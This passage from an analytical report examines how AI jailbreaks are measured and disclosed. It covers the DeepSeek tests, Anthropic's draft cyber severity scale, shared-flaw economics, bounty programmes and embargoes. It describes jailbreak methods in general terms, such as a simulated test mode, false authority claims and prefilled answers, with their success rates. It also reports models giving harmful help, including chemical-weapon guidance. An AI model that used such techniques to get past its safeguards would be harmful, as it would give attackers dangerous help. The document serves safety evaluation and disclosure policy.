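The 2% rate is the relevant one for somebody worried about attackers getting the stronger model's abilities. The 11% rate covers all harmful output from the product. The 20% rate is the closest to a test of the stronger model's own refusals, but it covers only requests that had already got past the filter. With the same models and filter, the product would score 2% through the API with fallback off and 11% in an app that falls back automatically.

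Fallback could also raise or lower a score like the Safety Index. The weaker model can still answer a harmless request that the filter flags, which raises the score, but it may also answer a harmful one, which lowers it.

### When DeepSeek can fairly be compared with a hosted service

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its models and also sells access to them through its own API. The US government and FAR.AI each tested its models but accessed them in different ways.

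CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* in 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most resistant model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own servers. The American models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, so CAISI had to reach them through a hosted service.

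The gap is therefore good evidence about what an attacker could get from each model, since anybody could have run DeepSeek's files just as CAISI did. It is weaker evidence about how well the companies had trained their models to refuse, and it doesn't show what DeepSeek's own app would have done. Comparing DeepSeek with an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, would be a fairer test of training, because both models could run on the same servers with no filters.

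FAR.AI tested a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, used DeepSeek's official API for every attack. The model refused all of their plain harmful requests, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Then they tried three jailbreaks:

| Attack, in general terms | Time needed | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
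|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates an unrestricted test mode | About 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| A false claim to special authority | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt | 99.6% |
| A false safety check, placed at the start of the model's answer | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the opening of the answer | 99.6% |

Somebody had written the public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. It worked on the new model without changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so attackers didn't have to accept much worse answers.

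Struppek and colleagues present this as a test of the model's built-in safeguards. Because they used the official API, they also tested any filters that DeepSeek was running there, and the attacks got past those too. The weights can't be safer than this, because someone who runs them can use the same three attacks and can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

The FAR.AI test is therefore the better one to compare with a test of a hosted American product, as long as the attacks are comparable. The attack that writes the opening of the model's answer can't be used in a comparison with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's API doesn't let outside users write that opening. The public jailbreak needs only an ordinary message, so a tester could try it on any service. But its creator built it to break a DeepSeek model, so a low success rate on GPT or Claude would mainly show that an attack made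 for one company's model doesn't carry over to another's. A fairer test would give the attacker the same 15 minutes with each product and let the attacker pick a different public jailbreak for each.

It also seems unlikely that DeepSeek did poorly in the CAISI test only because CAISI left out the company's filters. FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek through the company's own service eight months later and still succeeded almost every time. The model and the attacks had changed by then, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

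The two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro may become less alike over time. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its API that blocks all three attacks. A new test of the API might then show a success rate near zero, and DeepSeek could accurately report that it had fixed the problem in its hosted service. However, the attacks would still work on every downloaded copy.

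## A severity scale that measures against what rivals can do

The public rankings measure how often, or how cheaply, attackers get past a company's safeguards, but not how much the attackers gain over the tools they already had. In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 went back on sale, Anthropic published a draft scale centered on that gain, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to be able to discuss a jailbreak's severity in consistent terms, which they had not managed to do in June.

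Anthropic worked on the scale with partners in Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among them. Amazon had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak. All three companies develop AI models, so they were helping to write a scale that rates jailbreaks partly by comparison with their own models.

The scale follows the general design of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that FIRST, a US non-profit, owns CVSS, and that the scores reflect how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do. Scores run from 0 to 10 in five bands called None, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and Anthropic uses the same names. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues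 that nobody will ever fully solve jailbreaks, so organisations need a standard like CVSS to describe severity before they can decide what to fix first.

### Four scores and their sum

An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The scores for capability gain run from 0 to 4.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | What gets the lowest score | What gets the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
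| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does the technique work? | A single software flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | A lot of work by someone skilled with AI models | Very little, because the model does most of it |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

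Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and depends on whether the output would speed up an expert or only help a beginner. Ease of weaponisation concerns the skill with AI models needed to use the jailbreak. A prompt that anyone could paste into a chat window is easy to weaponise, but it adds little capability if it produces only a beginner's lesson in hacking. A technique that produces expert-level attack code adds a lot of capability, even if it is hard to weaponise because it takes a week of careful prompting.

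False alarms lower the score for capability gain. If only some of the model's outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which, the attacker still needs the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, which gives some justification for adding the scores. If each extra point on an axis means the danger is a few times greater, adding points amounts to multiplying the dangers, as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers.

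If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, which Anthropic also calls "Informational". The scale needs this rule because a jailbreak that adds nothing should have a severity of zero however easy and public it is, and a zero in a sum can't cancel the other scores.

The rule also magnifies small disagreements about capability gain. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective on many targets. One assessor decides that it adds nothing to existing tools, gives it a 0 for capability gain and ignores the other three axes. Another decides that it adds a little, gives it a 1 and adds the full score for each of the other axes.

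### Raising a level and lowering it

The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something basic about the model that will take a long time to fix. Or it may combine with other unfixed problems to create a greater risk.

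The ban on lowering a level is useful because developers often contest severity when researchers report jailbreaks, as Gleave describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Under Anthropic's rules, a developer couldn't lower the level by arguing that the real risk was lower than the score implied.

But a developer has more freedom before the assessor adds the scores, especially in choosing which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with. A generous choice can reduce the capability gain to zero. It is also unclear whether the assessor can raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring has stopped at zero. If not, the assessor couldn't later correct a bad choice of tools by pointing to an especially dangerous output.

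The discoverability axis has a similar problem. A technique can score 0 because the person who found it has agreed to keep it secret. That reasonably describes today's risk, but the score could rise overnight if that person or anyone else published the technique.

If Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that started the June dispute would get CJS-0 under these rules, regardless of its breadth, ease of use or discoverability. Anthropic published the rule within days of the end of a dispute in which it had relied on the same reasoning. This doesn't make the rule wrong, but it is a good reason for others to test it on cases where Anthropic has nothing at stake.

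### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the effect of the baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in a free component that very many Java programs use for logging, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool or model could. The capability gain would have been well above zero, so the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored 0 for breadth, but the assessor could still have raised the level because Log4Shell fits Anthropic's description of an output severe enough to need a response by itself.

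If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer, the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero. The level differs from the earlier case only because the baseline has changed.

The flaw itself still has a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. CVSS rates what an attacker could do to an unpatched server, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to the attacker's tools, so the two scores don't conflict. But people used to CVSS might easily misread CJS-0 as meaning the output was harmless.

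A score of zero seems clearly right for Log4Shell today, but that is partly because defenders have had a repair for years and their scanners look for the flaw. To separate the effect of those defenses from the effect of attackers' other tools, suppose that in early December 2021, before a repair existed, one jailbreak had worked on three companies' models and each model had found Log4Shell. Each jailbroken model would have added nothing to what the other two could do, but every server that used the component would still have been open to attack.

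The Log4Shell example therefore supports a discount for abilities that defenders have already learned to deal with, but it gives much weaker support for a discount based only on what other AI models can do.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS and lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponisation, so the Forum seems to have kept the core of the July draft.

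Discoverability isn't on Ferreira's list, but this is only weak evidence that the Forum dropped it. The list comes from a headline, and the Forum could have made discoverability part of ease of deployment. If the Forum did drop it, a jailbreak's score would no longer fall when a reporter promises secrecy or rise when the technique is published.

The clearest change is who is proposing the scale. The July draft came from one company that had just been in a dispute about a jailbreak, while the Forum had six member firms in June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*, gives the background). Wider ownership makes it harder for one developer to adjust the rules to suit itself. It protects less against a rule that suits all the members, and each of them could benefit from lower severity ratings for jailbreaks that also work on competitors'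 models.

The Frontier Model Forum had already noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026, that abilities that count as advanced today may later become commonplace. A company that sets a threshold for "advanced" abilities therefore has to decide whether the threshold should move too. The same choice arises for any severity scale with a rule like Anthropic's.

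### When attackers can switch

The argument for discounting a shared flaw is that attackers care about results, not whose model they use. If they can get the same help from another product, fixing one model just sends them to the other. The developer will have spent time on a fix that protects nobody, and may have neglected a jailbreak that gave attackers something new.

The argument can be put in terms of cost. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be what it costs an attacker to get a certain kind of help from each available model. An attacker who can switch freely pays the lowest of these costs. The security gained by repairing one model is

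lowest cost after the repair − lowest cost before the repair

The cost estimates in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* show how this works. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Finding one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost over $14,000, if one exists. Suppose these were the only models in the world and all of them could give the same help.

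| Models repaired | Attacker's lowest cost |
|---|---|
| None | $58 |
| Gemini only | $58 |
| Grok only | $278 |
| Grok and Gemini | Over $14,000 |

Fixing a flaw may become much more valuable once a competitor fixes its own model. Repairing Gemini alone gains nothing, since attackers would use Grok anyway. After xAI repairs Grok, the same repair to Gemini raises the attacker's cost by more than $13,700.

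The table also shows that, between two models, the discount applies only to the one that costs more to break. Google could argue that a jailbreak of Gemini adds little while Grok is cheaper to break. xAI couldn't defend Grok the same way by pointing to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though skilled teams have broken both. On these estimates, an attacker with $100 could afford a jailbreak of Grok but couldn't realistically switch to GPT-5.6 Sol.

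The first thing to check is therefore whether the models take equal effort to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests by UK AISI, Davies (2025) said that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This strengthens the case for a discount when an open-weight model can do what the attacker wants, because switching would save the attacker effort. Davies also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), so an assessor who knows that a rival is equally capable still has to find out how hard it is to jailbreak.

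The rival also has to match the jailbroken model across the whole range of tasks, with equally good answers. Matching it on five easy flaws doesn't show that attackers could switch to the rival for difficult ones. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduce a weak model's performance more than a strong one's, so a technique that works equally often on both can still be much more useful on the strong one.

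*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, has a more specific list of what to report about a capability gain: the bottleneck the model removes; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; and the human work and physical constraints that remain. An assessor could fill in this list for both models. If one model removes the need for an expert and the other only saves the expert an afternoon, attackers can't really switch between them, even if both get a "yes" for finding the flaw.

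Finally, the alternative has to remain available to attackers. A comparison with an open-weight model, such as one in Moonshot AI's Kimi family, stays valid as long as attackers keep the files, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A comparison with GPT-5.5 is valid only until OpenAI changes its safeguards or withdraws the model, which it could do as soon as next week.

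### Three models with one flaw

Even if all these conditions hold, the discount can fail when every company uses it. Suppose that one jailbreak works equally well on three invented models, Oak, Pine and Yew, and that no other tool gives the same help. Attackers use it to carry out 100 successful attacks a year. They can switch freely between the models.

| Models repaired | Successful attacks per year |
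|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any one | 100 |
| Any two | 100 |
| All three | 0 |

Oak's developer compares the jailbroken Oak with what attackers can already get from Pine and Yew, finds no capability gain, and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The developers of Pine and Yew do the same for their own models and get the same result. All three calculations are correct, but they attribute none of the 100 attacks to any model, even though repairing all three models would prevent all 100.

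The three scores cannot be added up, because each measures what would change if one company acted while the others did nothing. A government or an industry body needs to know what would happen if all the companies acted, and the scores do not measure that.

Whether Anthropic's draft produces three zeros depends on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic mentions scanners, public collections of attack code and "comparable publicly deployed resources". A rival that helps when someone simply asks clearly counts, but it is less clear whether one that helps only after a jailbreak does. If assessors left out help that requires a jailbreak, Oak, Pine and Yew would each have a capability gain, because none of them gives this help in response to a plain request.

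That narrower reading is better, and it would fit Anthropic's own argument in June that the other models needed no bypass. But it wouldn't completely remove the problem. If the three developers had each decided to allow the dangerous request, any newly jailbroken fourth model would still get a zero.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides up the risk by averaging the difference each participant makes over every order in which they could act. There are six orders for repairing Oak, Pine and Yew, and only the last repair in each order prevents any attacks. Each model comes last in two of the six, so its share is a third of the total, or about 33 attacks a year. With 20 models, each share would be five attacks. The shares shrink as more companies have the flaw, but they never reach zero and always add up to 100 attacks a year.

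One company's repair may also matter even if the others haven't repaired their models yet, because they might do so soon. Suppose that each of the three developers has a 50% chance of repairing its model within a month, independently of the others. The chance that attackers still have at least one working model then is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If Oak had never had the flaw, it would be 75% (1 − 0.5²). So Oak's flaw adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance that the attacks continue, although it added nothing on the day of the assessment. If Yew is an open-weight model, the attackers have a working model either way, and Oak's flaw adds nothing.

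The security company 0din.ai treats shared flaws in the opposite way. Its scoring system, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, is also inspired by CVSS, but one of its three dimensions is a "blast radius" that increases with the share of companies and models affected. The jailbreak of Oak, Pine and Yew would score higher than a jailbreak of Oak alone.

Each approach suits a different decision. If a security team at Oak can fix only one jailbreak this week, it should probably fix one that gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. A body that can warn all three companies should start with the shared jailbreak, because a single warning could prevent 100 attacks. Using the score meant for the first decision to make the second causes problems.

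The companies have at least one way to act together. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. If Oak's developer used this channel to warn the other two, all three could work on a fix together. A low severity score would make that less likely, because companies have little reason to send each other urgent warnings about a jailbreak they have all rated "Informational". The agreement also covers only the Forum's members, so it wouldn't reach a company like Moonshot AI.

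### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

The same reasoning appears in companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so help that was available elsewhere would not have been enough.

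OpenAI also compared its model's risks with those of competitors' models before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could make of it. They compared the result with other companies' open-weight models and with closed models, and found that it didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could already do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

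The argument was fairly strong in OpenAI's case, because attackers could already download the rival models and nobody could withdraw them. The researchers also checked gpt-oss against an absolute standard, the framework's "High" threshold for biological risk. Even after the harmful training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below that threshold.

Without an absolute standard, assessors can miss a large increase in capability that happens in small steps. Suppose the best public model can find 20% of the flaws in a large test set, and each new release can find 5 percentage points more than the best model before it. An assessor could reasonably call each gain over competitors small, but after ten releases attackers would have a model that can find 70% of the flaws, 50 percentage points more than at the start.

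Competition could make this worse. The company with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for everyone else, and it doesn't need to persuade anyone that its decision was safe. The others can then relax their safeguards one at a time, and each can accurately say it has added almost no risk.

Current frameworks do little to stop this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes the decision. A numerical threshold would help because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a riskier model. It is uncertain how often companies have used a competitor's behaviour to justify weaker safeguards. The clauses make this possible, and an outsider would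 usually see only the final decision.

A fixed baseline is one alternative. In the same 2025 framework, OpenAI compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. On that baseline, a competitor's release can't reduce a model's capability gain. But the comparison becomes less realistic every year, because it counts help that attackers can now get from many sources. This makes it a poor way to decide which of two jailbreaks to repair first, although it tracks the total effect of AI well.

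Another option is to estimate the harm directly. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes four quantities, which can be combined roughly as

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their chance of success from 10% to 15%, with the other quantities unchanged, expected harm would triple (2 × 1.5). An analyst could calculate expected harm with Oak, Pine and Yew all jailbroken and again with none jailbroken, and the difference would include the 100 attacks. The method's weakness is that its inputs are estimates from a panel of experts and from language models playing experts, who judge from benchmark scores how much an attacker would gain. The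 results are therefore much less certain than the formula makes them look.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is also relative to competitors, but it is based on their strengths, requiring only defences some of them already use. Under this standard, a company can't excuse a jailbreak by finding a rival with the same flaw.

### What defenders lose from a block

A good reply to the worry about falling standards is that many of the abilities in question are useful to defenders, who need to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Anthropic argues that if many widely available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find it too, so that someone can repair it.

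Suppose attackers can use any of three models to find 20 flaws in a hospital's software, but the hospital has approved only one of them for its staff. If that model's developer blocks requests to look for flaws, the attackers switch to another model and still find all 20. The hospital's security team can't switch so easily, and finds none. If the developer allows the requests, the team can find and repair the same 20 flaws. The block therefore makes the hospital less safe, because attackers can already get the same ability from other models.

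Anthropic has written this reasoning into the rules for Fable 5's classifiers. Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find counts as "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are meant to block. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find counts as "low-risk dual use", and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests, though it still blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. A request can therefore move from the first category to the second when a competitor releases a better model.

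To support the claim that defenders benefit more, Anthropic cites the US government's position that responsibly disclosing a new flaw is nearly always in the national interest. This supports finding flaws and reporting them, but it is weaker support for ignoring a jailbreak, because someone who jailbreaks a model to find flaws may not intend to report them. The benefit to defenders also depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. The hospital gains little from a list of 20 flaws if it needs six months to fix them and attackers need a week to use them.

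The defenders' argument also supports a different conclusion from the severity scale's. If an ability is so widespread that blocking it only hurts defenders, the developer should allow it openly, and then nobody needs a jailbreak. Anthropic did this when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. If the developer thinks the ability is too dangerous to allow, it is harder to see why getting around the block should have a severity of zero. Anthropic's safety margin provides a partial answer, because it blocks some harmless requests, and getting one of those past the block does no harm by itself.

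But the safety margin can't explain every CJS-0 rating. Fable 5's classifiers are also meant to block all requests for ransomware, programs that destroy data and tools for avoiding detection. Anthropic prohibits these because they help attackers far more than defenders, regardless of what other models will do. The severity scale makes no exception for them. If a jailbreak got Fable 5 to write ordinary ransomware that attackers could already get elsewhere, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though defenders would have lost nothing if the block had held.

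## Why outsiders can seldom check a claim about a rival

Anthropic's severity scale compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get from other companies' models. An outsider could check such a comparison by trying the jailbreak on each model and publishing the results. But many of the people best placed to do this have signed agreements that forbid them to publish, and several companies offer no proper way to report a jailbreak.

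Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, ran into these obstacles after finding a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper described the obstacles in an August 2026 essay written with FAR.AI's Gleave. Both have a stake in the subject, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and governments and might get more work if companies accepted more outside reports. But readers can check much of the essay against the companies' own published terms.

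### Which companies accept a report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes. The main options in 2026 were:

| Where to report | What it covers | Who can use it | Secrecy | Highest reward |
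|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the timing of publication with Anthropic | None |
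| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None stated | None stated |
| Google's feedback buttons | Bad answers in its products | Any user | None stated | None stated |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with its models | Anyone | None stated | None stated |

The essay goes slightly too far in claiming that people outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to report a jailbreak safely. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives an email address for jailbreaks, and Anthropic invited such emails again in its security bounty rules of May 2026. In January 2026, its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also had a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

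But it isn't clear how safe it would be for a person to use them. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. A competitor's testers would face the same problem unless they had permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Anybody can check whether a rival's model answers a plain, permitted request, but checking whether a jailbreak gets past its safeguards usually means asking for something the rival prohibits.

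In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

One unanswered email is weak evidence of how xAI usually treats reports, and a company can act on a report without replying. Later Grok models resisted this jailbreak much better when Barton-Cooper tried it. xAI may have used the report or improved its safeguards for other reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone prove negligence in court. This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains why xAI didn't reply.

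### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

Google has explained its position more fully than the other companies that exclude jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. They also wrote that Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fixing them all may be impossible.

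The point about sessions is weak for the most serious jailbreaks, because someone who gets help with a weapon endangers people who have never used the product. Duplicates are hard to recognise, and testers who compare companies face this problem too. The endless supply of jailbreaks is a good reason not to pay for every one, but OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by paying mainly for universal jailbreaks.

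Google also has trouble reproducing reports, even well-written ones with a video. Brown and Jaycox explain that its staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the problem appears only about once in a hundred tries. If it is that rare, a reviewer making 20 independent tries would have only an 18% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99²⁰) and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. An outsider checking a claim about a rival would need just as many tries if the problem were equally rare.

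Google kept the exclusion when it launched a new AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for problems with a model's content. Google asks people to report these through its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but couldn't describe the method used to get it. Google didn't acknowledge the reports or offer a way to track them.

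An older Google rule resembles a score of zero on Anthropic's severity scale. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI that were "already possible with other tools", such as getting an answer already available online. The person reporting a jailbreak may not know what other tools can do, and Google decides whether the exclusion applies.

Google has some of the most open disclosure terms. It asks for reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what researchers disclose, a policy that Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". These terms would suit an outside checker quite well, but they don't apply to jailbreaks, where they would help most, because jailbreaks are outside the reward programme.

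### What bounty hunters agree to

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), published in July, made a temporary programme permanent and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) stated that the agreement for the earlier version covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Anthropic's terms are similar. Participants in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or information about the models they tested. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely for safety research and related purposes.

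These terms make it hard to check a claim that a rival has the same flaw. Suppose a bounty hunter finds a jailbreak that works on Claude at the first try but on a rival's model only once in 50 tries, and reports it to Anthropic. If Anthropic then announced that the rival was equally vulnerable, the hunter couldn't correct the announcement without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI would have the same protection if it made a misleading claim about Claude.

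A bounty hunter may not even be free to warn the rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's bounty terms clearly allow participants to report the same jailbreak elsewhere. Anthropic's disclosure policy, by contrast, asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company, and promises never to restrict such reports. But that policy is for technical flaws in Anthropic's systems, so a biology bounty hunter can't safely rely on it. A hunter could avoid the doubt by emailing every company without signing anything, but would give up the chance at $35,000 from Anthropic and $50,000 from OpenAI.

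A developer can remove the ambiguity, as Anthropic did when it opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the June dispute. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. They attribute this openness to government pressure rather than to any difference in the severity of the risk.

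Pressure probably did matter, given the timing. There is also a reasonable argument for treating biology more strictly, because software companies can repair a flaw after someone reveals it, while nobody can withdraw published instructions for making a pathogen. That argument supports keeping the model's answers secret, but it doesn't justify requiring a participant to get permission to say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

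### Developers as graders

OpenAI and Anthropic both decide for themselves how serious a submission is. Anthropic grades answers on how detailed and accurate they are, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI published a clearer standard for the top reward in its GPT-5.5 programme. To earn it, a single prompt had to get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI gave smaller rewards at its discretion.

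A jailbreak that just meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak could easily fail OpenAI's five-question test. If the attack had an independent 75% chance of succeeding on each question, it would succeed on all five in a single run only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A developer could therefore truthfully report that nobody had won its top reward, even if FAR.AI had truthfully reported a universal jailbreak of the same model.

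Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate the jailbreaks submitted to them, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that developers set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. But a company that pays for jailbreaks presumably wants to know about them, and one that graded unfairly would lose its best jailbreak hunters. Outsiders can't tell which motive has more influence, because they don't see the rejected submissions.

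The essay proposes that developers publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and would publish the number of times it did so. That number would give outsiders some idea of whether the company was grading jailbreaks too low, without revealing any of them.

### Pliny's claim about every leading model

Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, claimed in July to have one technique that worked on all leading models. Pliny withheld the technique, and nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the claim since.

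The screenshots that Pliny posted in June didn't settle the earlier claim. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* still treated it as unconfirmed after the government had acted. When a technique is withheld, outsiders have even less to examine, and a failed test can't disprove the claim that it works, because the tester won't have used the right prompt.

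The July claim has some basis. Gleave's team has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer, and by late 2025 UK AISI had found them in every system it tested. But claiming that a single technique works on all models is much stronger than claiming that each model is vulnerable to a different one. None of the 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's July test was universal on all four companies' models. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on many models but failed completely on Anthropic's newer ones.

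Pliny could have the claim checked without publishing the technique. A neutral tester could choose new harmful requests, send them to each company's public product with and without the technique, and publish only the results. If the technique worked on 20 out of 20 independent requests, the tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate on that product was at least 86%, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. With five out of five, the minimum would be only about 55%. Pliny could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. The fingerprint would later prove that Pliny had the prompt in July, though not that the prompt worked.

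### The case for secrecy

Pliny had a good reason not to publish a working attack, because anyone can copy a prompt within seconds, while the companies need time to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge the danger and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak models.

Secrecy may also be justified for a while after a fix, because the details could help attackers find a reworded version of the jailbreak that still works. Even a list that only names the weak models can lead attackers to the weakest one, although it also puts pressure on that model's developer.

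But most of the information an outsider needs to check a comparison, such as the number of tries and the date of any fix, would be of little use to an attacker. An agreement that covers all findings hides this information along with the prompt.

Too much secrecy can also cause the disclosures it is meant to prevent. Some people refuse to sign confidentiality agreements and post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

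### Limited embargoes

Security researchers have long handled this conflict with an embargo. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies, gives them a few months to fix it, and then publishes. During the embargo, the finder can still share the details privately with others who need them.

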